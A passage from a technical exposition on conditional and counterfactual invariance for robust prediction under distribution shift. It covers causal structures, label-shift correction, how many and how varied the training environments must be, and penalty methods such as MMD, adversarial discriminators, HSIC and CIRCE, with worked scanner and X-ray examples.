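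Under these assumptions, Wang and Veitch prove that essentially three causal structures are possible, and that a counterfactually invariant representation satisfies a different condition in each. In the table, "core features" are the parts of X that Z does not affect.

| Structure | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the core features | Predicting eye disease from a photograph | Conditional invariance |
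| Confounded outcome: the core features and U both cause the label | Predicting whether readers will find a review helpful, when upbeat people both write and judge differently | Marginal invariance |
| Confounded descendant: the core features cause the label, and U affects it only through them | Predicting a disease from tests that measure its causes as well as its effects | Predictive invariance |

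The proof uses the paths from E to the core features. In the anti-causal structure, the path is E → U → Y → core features, and conditioning on Y blocks it. In the confounded-outcome structure, the path is E → U → Y ← core features. Y is a collider on this path, so the core features are independent of E but become dependent on it after conditioning on Y, and requiring conditional invariance would exclude them. In the confounded-descendant structure, the path is E → U → core features → Y, so E gives no further information about Y once the core features are known.

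In this model, the environment acts on the image through U and Z, whereas in Y → X ← E it acts directly. Conditional invariance is the right choice for both graphs because in both, E can be associated with the core features only through the label.

This result helps explain why comparisons of methods have been inconsistent. Wang and Veitch point out that many benchmarks are anti-causal but leave out methods that enforce conditional invariance. They cite work by Tachet des Combes and colleagues in which conditional methods consistently did better than marginal ones, and attribute this to the anti-causal structure of the test problems. They proposed that explanation after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments in which they set the causal structure themselves.

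In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) adopt the same three pairings and stress that the wrong condition can discard useful information. They also note that one hospital dataset may contain variables of all three kinds, which makes it harder to choose a condition when the graph is unknown.

### Why conditional invariance is not sufficient

When the label causes the observation, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy conditional invariance, but a predictor can satisfy conditional invariance without being counterfactually invariant. In medical imaging, for example, conditional invariance compares groups of patients at different hospitals, while counterfactual invariance compares each patient with the same patient under a different scanner.

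Suppose a feature is meant to indicate a disease. It is wrong for the lightest quarter of patients with the old scanner and for the heaviest quarter with the new one. Weight is unrelated to the disease and to the choice of hospital. With either scanner, the feature is wrong for 25% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones, so it satisfies conditional invariance exactly. Yet half of all patients would get a different reading if they were scanned with the other scanner.

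In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that independence conditions alone put no bound on the share of patients whose reading would change if the other scanner were used. They take a binary variable that has the same distribution under both values of Z and describe every causal model consistent with it. By their formula, if a feature has an error rate of 25% with either scanner, this share could be anything from 0 to 50%. For a feature that is + half the time for reasons unrelated to disease, the range is 0 to 100%. Only one of the infinitely many models in each range has a share of exactly zero.

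Anthis and Veitch seem to contradict this, since they prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group criterion in several settings. For example, it is equivalent to equalised odds in a dataset that includes only people who had laboratory tests, where both disease and socioeconomic status affect who is tested. But they assume that causal effects do not cancel exactly, which rules out cases like the two scanners above. That assumption may be reasonable for quantities that occur in nature, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is less safe for learned features, because training with an invariance penalty favours features with balanced distributions, and balancing two scanners' errors lowers the penalty as much as removing the scanners' influence.

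The experiment with marked words suggests that the gap can be small in practice, because a penalty on distributions left only 1.4% of individual predictions sensitive to the mark. But the mark was simple and easy to separate from the rest of the text, and a scanner's influence on an X-ray may not be.

The choice of training environments also matters, because a feature can satisfy conditional invariance at every training hospital and fail it at a new one. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both training environments, it would have satisfied conditional invariance there and still failed it in the test environment. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish features that are conditionally invariant across the training environments from those that are also invariant in the target environment. Only the second kind supports guarantees about accuracy in the target environment.

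### Features that combine environment-dependent measurements

Conditional invariance does not require a model to drop every measurement that the environment affects. In the earlier brightness example, the two measurements were

X₁ = Y + E and X₂ = E,

with the label coded as +1 or −1. Neither measurement satisfies conditional invariance alone. Among ill patients, X₁ equals 1 + E, which changes from scanner to scanner, and X₂ reveals the scanner outright. But X₁ − X₂ equals Y, so its distribution given the label is the same everywhere. It is also counterfactually invariant, since changing the scanner shifts both measurements by the same amount.

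Wu and colleagues define conditionally invariant components broadly enough to include such cases. The definition applies to any function φ(X), whether or not φ picks out individual measurements. In their general anti-causal model, the observation in environment m is

X = f_m(Y) + noise,

where the function f_m may differ between environments but the noise has the same distribution in all of them. In the brightness example, f_m(Y) is the pair (Y + e, e), where e is the brightness that the scanner in environment m adds. Both entries vary with the environment, but their difference does not.

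X₁ − X₂ satisfies marginal invariance only if the disease is equally common at every hospital, because the difference has the same distribution as the label. It satisfies predictive invariance even under label shift, because the difference determines the label with certainty, however common the disease is. Keeping X₁ and X₂ as separate features would also satisfy predictive invariance, but it would violate conditional invariance.

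It is less clear how often such combinations exist. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. "Almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if one drew the model's probabilities at random from a continuous range. Exact cancellations like X₁ − X₂ are among these exceptions. But real scanners aren't drawn at random, and one that adds a constant to every pixel would produce the cancellation for a physical reason.

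An approximate cancellation can still be useful. If the corner of the image recorded only 90% of the added brightness, X₁ − X₂ would equal Y + 0.1E, which still depends on the scanner. Keeping only the sign of the difference would remove that dependence for any scanner with E between −10 and 10.

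## What does the condition guarantee in a new environment?

Conditional invariance, φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, guarantees that a classifier's error rate for each label is the same in every environment where the condition holds. The proof is short. Let h be any fixed classifier whose input is φ(X), and let r_y(e) be its error rate among cases with label y in environment e:

r_y(e) = Σ P(φ | Y = y, E = e), summed over the feature values φ for which h(φ) ≠ y.

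Under conditional invariance, the probabilities in this sum do not depend on e, so the error rate is the same number r_y everywhere. The total error is the average of these rates, weighted by the label frequencies:

R(e) = Σ_y P(Y = y | E = e) · r_y.

Only the label frequencies can differ between environments, so only they can change the total error. For example, if a classifier misses 10% of ill patients and gives a false alarm for 30% of healthy ones, its total error is 20% where half the patients are ill and 28% where a tenth are. The shape rule in the running example is wrong in 25% of cases with either label, so its total error is 25% whatever the label frequencies are.

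The condition guarantees stable error rates, but not low ones. A constant φ satisfies it, and a classifier built on a constant is always right about one label and always wrong about the other. φ also doesn't have to isolate the individual core features. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) study hidden variables that cause the label, and prove that invariance alone cannot identify them. A model can scramble the variables in any invertible way and undo the scrambling in its final step, which leaves every prediction unchanged. They add that this does not matter if the aim is only robust prediction.

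If the condition holds only approximately, the change in total error splits into two parts:

R(new) − R(old) = Σ_y [P_new(y) − P_old(y)] · r_y(old) + Σ_y P_new(y) · [r_y(new) − r_y(old)].

The first sum is the effect of label shift, and the second is the effect of features that turn out not to be invariant. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a bound of this kind for any number of labels. Anyone with a small labelled sample from the new environment can estimate the two sums separately to find out which problem they have.

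The proof assumes that the condition holds in the new environment, which training data cannot confirm. In one case, though, it follows from a causal assumption. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider a model that detects pneumonia from X-rays, with the patient's sex V recorded during training. They allow the share of women among ill patients and among healthy ones to differ at a new hospital, but assume that images of patients with a given sex and disease status have the same distribution everywhere. Any model whose output is independent of sex given disease status in training, f(X) ⊥ V | Y, then has the same average loss at every such hospital. For example, if a model misses 10% of ill women and 30% of ill men, it misses 20% of ill patients where half of them are women, and 28% where a tenth are. A model that misses 20% of both groups misses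 20% of ill patients whatever the share of women.

Makar and D'Amour also assume overlap, meaning that the training data contain every combination of sex and disease that will occur later. Their result therefore covers a new mix of known scanners, but not a scanner that supplied no training images, because that scanner is a new value of V.

### The best invariant predictor

Veitch and colleagues ask whether the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best one in a new environment. Their answer, Theorem 4.2, covers a training distribution P and a target distribution Q that are "causally compatible", meaning they share the same causal graph and label frequencies. P and Q can differ only in the distribution of an unobserved common cause U of the label Y and the unwanted factor Z, or in the rule that selects cases into the dataset.

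Let f* be the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest expected training loss, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. Write C for the part of X that Z does not affect. The theorem states that f* also has the lowest expected loss under Q among counterfactually invariant predictors, provided that one of these conditions holds:

- The label causes the observation.
- The observation causes the label, Y and Z may be subject to selection but have no common cause, and their association is purely spurious.
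- The observation causes the label, Y and Z may have a common cause but are not subject to selection, their association is purely spurious, and the effect of C is additive: Y = g(C) + g̃(U) + ξ, where the noise ξ averages zero for every value of C.

The anti-causal case needs the fewest assumptions and has the simplest proof. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only C, and under either loss the best such predictor is the average label given C. By Bayes' rule, that average depends on P(C | Y) and P(Y). P(C | Y) is the same under P and Q because C is independent of both the common cause and the selection rule given the label, and P(Y) is the same by assumption. The third case needs additivity because U could otherwise change how C relates to the label.

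In general, f* is not minimax (Theorem 4.4), so another predictor may have a lower worst-case loss across the compatible environments. f* is minimax if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and Y and Z overlap. The purely spurious association is now required in the anti-causal case too. Overlap means that the joint distribution of Y and Z is discrete and that every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

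To see why, suppose a predictor beats f* in some environment by using a cue, which helps it on certain combinations of cue and label. Because of overlap, the same cue values also occur with the opposite label, and the predictor does worse than f* on those cases. A different selection rule can fill a compatible environment with them, so the predictor does worse than f* there. This happens to a model that follows colour when the agreement between colour and label drops from 90% to 10%.

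The counterexample for the general case is a feature that appears only if Y and Z are both 1. For example, a sign of disease might be visible only in images from a sharp scanner, with nothing else of use in any image. The scanner affects the feature, so a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore it and output the base rate. But every patient whose image shows the sign is ill, so the sign is safe to use as evidence. A predictor that reports certainty when it sees the sign, and the base rate otherwise, never has a higher loss than f* in any environment.

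### Adjusting to new label frequencies

Theorem 4.2 assumes that label frequencies stay fixed because the shape rule can otherwise do worse than always giving the same answer. If only 20% of cases in a new environment are +, the shape rule is still right 75% of the time, as guaranteed, but always answering − is right 80% of the time.

The shape rule does worse because its log-odds of ±1.10 assume equally common labels. If π₀ is the share of + labels in training and π is the share in the new environment, the correction is

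new log-odds = old log-odds + ln [π / (1 − π)] − ln [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

With π₀ = 0.5 and π = 0.2, this subtracts 1.39. The label is now + with probability 43% given a + shape and 8% given a − shape. Both are below half, so the corrected classifier also always predicts −. Its probabilities are still useful, because a doctor should act on a + shape if missing an ill patient is more than a third worse than a false alarm.

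The correction needs π, and one can estimate it without any labels from the new environment. The shape rule answers + for 75% of + cases and 25% of − cases, and by conditional invariance it does so everywhere. If it answers + for 35% of the new images, then

0.35 = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π),

so π = 0.2. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, develop this idea for any number of labels, where the single equation becomes a system of linear equations. The coefficients come from the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each answer for each true label. They make three assumptions: P(X | Y) is the same in both environments, every label in the new environment also occurs in training, and the matrix is invertible. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate as long as its answers carry some information about every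 label.

The motivating example is a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. If the detector catches 60% of cases and flags 0.04% of healthy patients, which is consistent with the August figures, the same equation gives a true January rate of about 8%.

An inaccurate classifier makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 unlabelled images, the observed share of 35% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Solving for π divides this by 0.75 − 0.25, so the estimate of π has a standard error of about 3 points. If the rule had classified 55% and 45% of the two groups as +, the divisor would have been 0.10 and the standard error about 16 points. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound of the same form, with the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as the divisor.

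*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One adds a penalty that keeps the estimated frequencies close to those in training, which reduces noise when data are scarce. The other maximises likelihood iteratively. It corrects the probabilities using the current guess for π, averages them over the new images to get the next guess, and repeats these steps until the guess settles. In the example, the guess starts at 0.5, moves to 0.425 and then 0.370, and eventually reaches 0.2.

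These methods depend heavily on invariance. Lipton and colleagues assume that the whole image has a stable distribution given the label, which is false whenever there are environment cues. Conditional invariance makes the assumption true of φ(X) even if it is false of X. In an environment where 20% of labels are + and colour matches the label 10% of the time, colour is + in 74% of the images. If someone uses colour instead of shape, with the pooled training rates of 85% and 15%, the equation gives π = 0.84, about four times the true value. The error would be detectable from the calculation only if the observed share were above 85% or below 15%, which is impossible under the assumed rates.

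### What it costs to drop a cue

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy in any environment where the cue would have worked. The table compares three classifiers when labels are equally common. "Ordinary training" is the best predictor on the pooled data, and it follows colour. The last column shows the best result possible if the reliability of colour were known.

| Colour matches label | Shape only | Ordinary training | Colour's reliability known |
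|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | 90% |

Dropping colour lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points in the first training environment. It raises accuracy only where colour matches the label less than 75% of the time, so someone who expects future environments to resemble the training ones should keep colour. For a hospital that will use a detector only on its own scanners, ordinary training may well be the better choice.

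The loss of accuracy can be much smaller than this. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to judge whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first. Words such as "not" are a cue for contradiction, so they penalised the model's dependence on that cue. The conditional penalty considerably improved accuracy for the worst combination of cue and label, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. When they made the penalty too strong, the model gave the same answer for every input. This satisfies the condition perfectly, but gives zero accuracy for the worst combination.

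### Using cues when unlabelled data can check them

The last row of the table suggests a different policy, because a reversed cue is as informative as a reliable one if the model can account for the reversal. Jiang and Veitch learn whether the cue has reversed from a few labelled examples in the new environment, but in some cases unlabelled examples are enough.

In the running example, we can count how often shape and colour agree. If colour matches the label with probability q, shape and colour agree with probability 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q). They agree 70% of the time in the first training environment, 65% in the second and 30% in the test environment, so q is 0.10 in the test environment. A model can then assign colour log-odds of 2.20 in favour of the opposite label and be right 90% of the time.

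*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) turns this into a method called Stable Feature Boosting. In training, the method learns a predictor that uses stable features, and it also learns a separate set of cues. In the new environment, the stable predictor assigns provisional labels, and a second model learns to predict those labels from the cues. The method corrects the second model for the known error rates of the provisional labels. It then adds the two models' log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of the base rate once so that the base rate isn't counted twice.

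The paper proves that, for two labels, this recovers the best possible classifier, given enough unlabelled data and three assumptions. The stable features must satisfy predictive invariance, be independent of the cues given the label, and carry some information about the label in the new environment. Even a stable predictor barely better than chance is enough, although it needs more data. Under label shift, core features in an anti-causal problem violate predictive invariance, so one would have to correct the stable predictor's label frequencies first.

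On synthetic anti-causal data with the same structure as the running example, accuracy in the test environment was 9.9% with ordinary training, 74.9% with IRM and 89.2% with Stable Feature Boosting. On Colored MNIST, adapting to the unlabelled test images raised the method's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained on labelled test data. Gains were smaller on more natural images. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, adaptation raised accuracy by two to three points in each style. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

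The independence assumption may not hold in practice. Suppose that in a new environment colour depends only on shape, matching it in 70% of images whatever the label. Shape and colour agreed at the same rate in the first training environment, so the calculation again gives q = 0.90. But colour now matches the label only 60% of the time and adds no information about it beyond what shape provides. The adapted model would follow colour and be 15 points less accurate than shape alone. Violations don't always do this much damage. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, shape directly influenced the cue, and adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%.

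Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, make a simpler decision, which is only whether to use a cue at all. They fit one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled data. Then they learn from the training environments which predictor works best for which summary of the unlabelled data, such as the features' variances and correlations. In their main example,

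Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where every term on the right has variance 1 and C₁ is unobserved. X is useful because it stands in for C₁. The best predictor from C₂ and X gives X a weight of ½, which reduces the squared error from 2 to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise with variance v to X, the error becomes 1.5 + v/4, so X does harm once v exceeds 2. The extra noise also increases the variance of X, which anyone can measure without labels.

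This example is not anti-causal, because X shares a cause with the label and is not its effect, but the same policy could apply to scanners. The policy requires that some training environments disrupted the cue, since otherwise there is nothing to learn from, and that harmful changes look different from harmless ones in the unlabelled data. Zuo and Wang show that no summary is sufficient when two changes look the same in that data but require different features. Their method beat fixed sets of features in simulations and two applications, though the gains were small in one application, predicting income from census data.

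### Whether invariance extends beyond the training environments

A cue that matches the label equally often in every training environment satisfies conditional invariance there, so no penalty can distinguish it from a core feature. More images do not help, because the environments are identical in this respect.

Kamath and colleagues prove that, in the two-feature example, any representation that satisfies predictive invariance in two environments with different colour rates also satisfies it for every other colour rate. In principle, the difference between the two rates can be small.

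With more cues, two environments are not enough. Suppose an image has two numerical cues, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) times some strength, plus noise that is the same everywhere. The strengths are 3 and 1 at one hospital, and 1 and 3 at another. Each cue alone violates conditional invariance, but their sum satisfies it because its strength is 4 at both hospitals. At a third hospital with strengths of −3 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label. Including a hospital with strengths of 2 and 1 in the training data would have revealed that the sum is not invariant, because its strength there is 3.

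In general, a weighted sum of d cues goes undetected if its total strength is equal in all m training environments. This condition gives m − 1 equations in the d weights, which always have a non-trivial solution if m ≤ d. Ruling out every such sum therefore requires at least d + 1 environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) gave the first formal analysis of IRM for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the label generates both core features and d cues with normally distributed noise, and the observation is a function of both. They found that when this function is linear, IRM recovers the best core-only predictor if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, IRM relies on cues, and some predictor that uses only cues has a lower training error than the best core-only one.

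Collecting that many environments seems infeasible for images, where d could be in the thousands. Later methods need fewer because they use more information from each. One algorithm in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, 2023) compares the average features for a single label and also needs d + 1 environments. With k labels, each environment supplies k averages, so about d/k + 1 environments suffice. Another algorithm also compares variances and correlations, and it needs only a fixed number of environments, however many cues there are. These guarantees hold for models in which the cues form a linear subspace, so they do not transfer directly to raw pixels.

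Non-linear models have a further problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost identical to the core-only predictor on the training data, and almost optimal by IRM's criterion, but ignores cues only in the region where the training data lie. In any environment whose cues are far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and its accuracy is close to zero if the cues reverse. It would also pass a test of conditional invariance, since the test uses only training data. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not how often training produces one like it.

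### How different the environments have to be

The number of environments matters less than how they differ. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a separation parameter γ. For each cue, they find the gap between its highest and lowest expected values across environments, given the core features. γ is the largest such gap over all cues, averaged (as a root mean square) over the values of the core features. They prove that if the cues' strengths are the same in every environment, so that γ is zero, no amount of data can identify the core features.

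A large γ is not sufficient, because it reflects only the cue that varies most. In the example of the two hospitals, each cue's strength changes by 2, yet the sum never changes. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a condition of directional richness. Let μ_e be the list of cue strengths in environment e, and define the matrix

F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ, summed over all pairs of environments.

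The smallest eigenvalue of F measures variation in the direction that varies least. It is zero for the two hospitals because there is no variation along the sum of the cues. If it is positive, only the core features pass the invariance test, apart from exceptional coincidences. A positive value requires at least one more environment than there are cue dimensions, which is the threshold from the counting argument.

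When the smallest eigenvalue is at least proportional to γ², the number of samples needed in each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m γ²),

where d is now the total number of feature dimensions, k the number of core dimensions and m the number of environments. Well below this number, every method fails on some problem of this kind. Well above it, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/γ². Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data needed. The running example shows why. For the gap between colour rates of 90% and 80% to be twice its standard error, one needs about 100 images per environment. For 90% and 88%, one needs about 2,000.

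Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest computing how much the correlation between each feature of an ordinarily trained model and the label varies across environments. If the typical variation is small, they recommend looking for more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones.

Their experiments on real images support the advice less clearly than the theory does. On Colored MNIST, going from no diversity to high diversity raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for IRM, but also from 54% to 76% for ordinary training. Varied environments apparently helped mostly by making colour less predictive in the pooled data. On two other benchmarks, the "high diversity" setting removed the shared association between cue and label, so we can learn little from those results about the value of diversity itself.

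Zhou and colleagues generate the label from the core features and assume that P(Y | core features) is the same in every environment. In the X-ray problem, the label causes the features, so this assumption holds only if label frequencies are stable across environments or reweighting has equalised them. But the cues in their analysis of sample sizes are effects of the label, as they are in the X-ray problem. The impossibility result for identical environments, the count of environments and the rough 1/γ² scaling all come from how the cues behave, so they should also hold for the X-ray problem. The exact rates depend on a continuous label and normally distributed data.

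Zhou and colleagues also argue that even with enough data, learning the right features may take too much computation in practice. They construct problems in which an exhaustive search can find the single core direction from a number of samples polynomial in the problem size. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to finding it would contradict a hypothesis about how hard it is to find sparse patterns in data. This holds even with only two environments. The result concerns worst cases and depends on the hypothesis, which they motivate by known hard problems but do not derive from them. In their construction, a single added coordinate carries the label-dependent shift between environments, and it is easy to detect. The hard part is finding the one direction that predicts the label among many that are stable but useless, which would be just as hard with one environment and without the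 added coordinate.

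## How is the condition enforced during training?

Most methods enforce conditional invariance only approximately, by adding a penalty to the training loss. If ℓ is the prediction loss and w is the final classifier, the problem is to

minimise [average of ℓ(w(φ(x)), y)] + λ · D(φ).

The invariance penalty D(φ) measures how much the distribution of φ(X) given the label differs between the training environments, and λ sets its weight. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

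A neural network learns from small batches of examples, and one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images from all the training environments and compute their features.
2. Group the images by label, and split each group by environment.
3. Within each label, measure how much the features differ between environments, and add up the results to get D(φ).
4. Adjust φ and w slightly in the direction that lowers the whole objective.

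With more than two environments, step 3 compares every pair. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that if features match within each label for every pair, conditional invariance holds across all the training environments. It also proves that the best exactly invariant representation can never keep more information about the label when environments are added, because each new environment adds constraints.

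The methods below differ mainly in how they carry out step 3.

### Matching means and variances

The simplest penalty compares average features. For two environments it is

D(φ) = Σ_y ‖mean of φ given y in environment 1 − mean of φ given y in environment 2‖².

In the running example, we code the colour + as 1 and − as 0. Among cases labelled +, the average colour is 0.90 in the first training environment and 0.80 in the second, a difference of +0.1. Among cases labelled −, the averages are 0.10 and 0.20, a difference of −0.1. The penalty on colour is therefore 0.1² + (−0.1)² = 0.02. Shape averages 0.75 and 0.25 for the two labels in both environments, so its penalty is zero. If we didn't group cases by label, the two differences for colour would cancel, and its penalty would also be zero.

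Predicting the label from colour gives the wrong answer in 15% of the pooled training data, and predicting it from shape does so in 25%. If we use the error rate as the loss, the objective is 0.15 + 0.02λ for colour and 0.25 for shape, so shape has the lower objective once λ exceeds 5.

Rescaling the features can reduce this penalty without removing the colour information. If φ contains colour multiplied by 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the final classifier can multiply the feature by 10 to undo the change. One remedy, used by Veitch and colleagues, is to penalise the model's output instead, because shrinking the output changes the predictions.

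A penalty that matches only means also misses differences in spread. Suppose a feature equals +3 or −3 when the colour is +, and +1 or −1 when the colour is −, with the sign chosen at random. Its mean is zero for both labels in both environments, so the penalty is zero, but later layers can recover the colour by squaring the feature. The variances differ between environments. For the label +, the variance is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 in the first environment and 7.4 in the second. For the label −, it is 1.8 and 2.6. A penalty that also matches variances would detect this feature. With several features, the penalty would need to match covariances as well, because two features can each look stable while the correlation between them changes.

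Two distributions can still differ when their means and variances agree. For example, a feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1. So does a feature that is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or +2 with equal probability.

### Matching whole distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) covers such cases. It is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a chosen class. In practice one specifies the class through a kernel k, which scores how similar two feature vectors are, and computes

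MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 · average of k(a, b),

where a and a′ come from one environment and b and b′ from the other. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), for which MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Veitch and colleagues compute MMD separately for each label in every batch and add up the results.

For colour coded as 0 and 1, MMD² is the squared difference in means times a constant, so it has no advantage over the simpler penalty in this case. But MMD² would detect both the feature with unequal variances and the one with equal means and variances.

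How well it does so depends on σ. If σ is much larger than the typical distance between feature vectors, MMD² is approximately the squared difference in means divided by σ², so the method only matches means. If σ is much smaller, every image is similar only to itself, and a batch contains almost no usable information. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) searched over kernel bandwidths of 10, 100 and 1,000 and penalty weights λ of 10³, 10⁵ and 10⁷. A value of λ that works in one project is therefore a poor guide to what would work in another.

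### Training an adversary

One can also train a second network, called a discriminator, to guess the environment from the features, and train φ to make it fail. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, use a separate discriminator for each label, so that it has to find differences between environments among images with the same label. For label y, the discriminator D_y tries to maximise

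V_y = Σ_e average of log D_y(e | φ(x)),

where the average runs over images with label y from environment e, and D_y(e | φ(x)) is the probability that it assigns to the correct environment. The network φ tries to minimise the same quantity. Li and colleagues prove that if the discriminator is always the best possible one, φ reaches the minimum exactly when the feature distributions are equal in all environments.

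In the running example, the best discriminator for the label + predicts the first environment when the colour is + and the second when it is −. It is right (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 55% of the time. A discriminator given only the shape can do no better than 50%.

A gradient-reversal layer between the two networks lets both learn in a single pass. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the error signal that improves the discriminator pushes φ in the direction that makes the discriminator worse.

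A discriminator for a rare label has few images to learn from and tends to overfit. Li and colleagues therefore add another discriminator that sees all labels together, and weight the images so that each label counts equally in every environment. Without the weights, this discriminator could predict the environment from label frequencies alone, and φ would have to discard information about the label to prevent this. The extra term can only supplement the per-label terms. In the running example the labels are already balanced, so it enforces only marginal invariance, which colour satisfies.

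The weakness of using an adversary is that the discriminator can fail either because the features are invariant or because it is too small or too poorly trained to find the difference. One can check by freezing φ after training and fitting a new, larger discriminator to its features.

### Comparing images of the same object

Sometimes nobody has recorded the environment, but the data include several images of the same person or object. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group images that share both a label and an identity, and penalise differences in the model's output within each group:

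D(f) = (1/m) Σ_j (1/|S_j|) Σ_{i ∈ S_j} (f(x_i) − f̄_j)²,

where S_1, …, S_m are the groups and f̄_j is the average output in group j. If two X-rays of the same ill patient get different scores, something other than the disease or the patient must have caused the difference.

Most images can each be in a group of their own, where they add nothing to the penalty. With no repeats at all, the penalty is zero and the method is ordinary training. In a two-dimensional example with 20,000 data points, about 500 repeats were enough to make the classifier ignore the cue. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also prove that, when cues affect the image linearly and there are at least as many repeats as cue dimensions, a very strong penalty protects a logistic regression against arbitrarily large shifts in the cues. One can create repeats by editing an image, for example by rotating it or changing its brightness,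 and giving the copies the same identity.

This penalty is closer to counterfactual invariance than the others because it compares readings of the same patient from different scanners. Even a perfect discriminator would miss the problem with the earlier feature, which is wrong for the lightest patients on the old scanner and the heaviest on the new one. But if every patient had been scanned on both machines, the feature would be 0 on one and 1 on the other for half of them. Each of those pairs has a variance of 0.25, so the penalty, averaged over all patients, would be 0.125.

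The method only finds cues that vary within a group. If each patient always goes to the same hospital, the hospital's marks never vary within a group, and the model can keep using them. The method can also suppress real evidence. If a patient's pneumonia worsens between two scans, the penalty discourages the model from responding to the change.

### Continuous labels and kernel dependence measures

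Grouping by label fails if the label is a quantity such as a patient's age, because hardly any two images share the same value. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest dividing the range into bins. But the label still varies within a bin, so if one hospital's patients are at the older end of the bin, even core features will differ between hospitals.

Kernel measures of dependence offer another solution. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is large when images with similar features also tend to have similar environments. Behnam and Wang estimate it as

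HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K H L H),

where K contains the similarity of the features for each pair of images, L contains the similarity of their environments, and H subtracts averages. With suitable kernels, the true HSIC is zero only if features and environment are independent. It handles many environments at once, as well as numerical factors such as the angle of the light.

HSIC by itself tests marginal invariance. To condition on the label, Behnam and Wang predict the features and the environment separately from the label, then apply HSIC to the two sets of residuals. This works if the residuals are jointly independent of the label, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a feature is 4 for ill patients and −4 for healthy ones at one hospital, but 2 and −2 at another, where the scanner has lower contrast. If all four groups are equally large, the averages for the two labels are 3 and −3. The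 residuals are then +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones at the first hospital, and −1 and +1 at the second. These differences cancel when the labels are pooled, as +0.1 and −0.1 did earlier, so the residuals have the same distribution at both hospitals and the test detects no dependence. Yet anyone who knows the label can tell the hospital from the feature.

*Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) avoids it with a measure called CIRCE. Let Z be the environment or another unwanted factor. CIRCE checks whether any function of the features correlates with a function of the label multiplied by the part of Z (or of a function of Z) that the label does not predict. With a rich enough set of functions, CIRCE is zero exactly when conditional invariance holds. In the contrast example, if the hospitals are coded as Z = ½ and Z = −½ and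 the labels as Y = 1 and Y = −1, the average of φ · Z is zero but the average of φ · Y · Z is 0.5, so CIRCE detects the dependence.

Including non-linear functions of Z also matters. In one experiment, a network had to predict the vertical position Y of a shape in an image. The shape's horizontal position was Y + αZ², where Z was random noise, symmetric around zero and unrelated to Y. When α is small, the horizontal position is an excellent shortcut for predicting Y. A penalty on the plain covariance with Z doesn't detect this shortcut, because Z and Z² are uncorrelated. CIRCE can detect it because it also uses non-linear functions of Z.

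CIRCE also takes less computation than the alternatives. Predicting Z from the label does not involve φ, so Pogodin and colleagues do it once, on separate data, before training starts. An earlier kernel measure, HSCIC, requires three such regressions and repeats two of them in every batch because φ keeps changing. CIRCE's regression still requires plenty of data, because even in favourable conditions its error shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples.

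### Changing the training data instead

A different approach is to reweight or resample the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Makar and colleagues assume that someone has recorded the unwanted factor V during training, and give each example the weight

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v).

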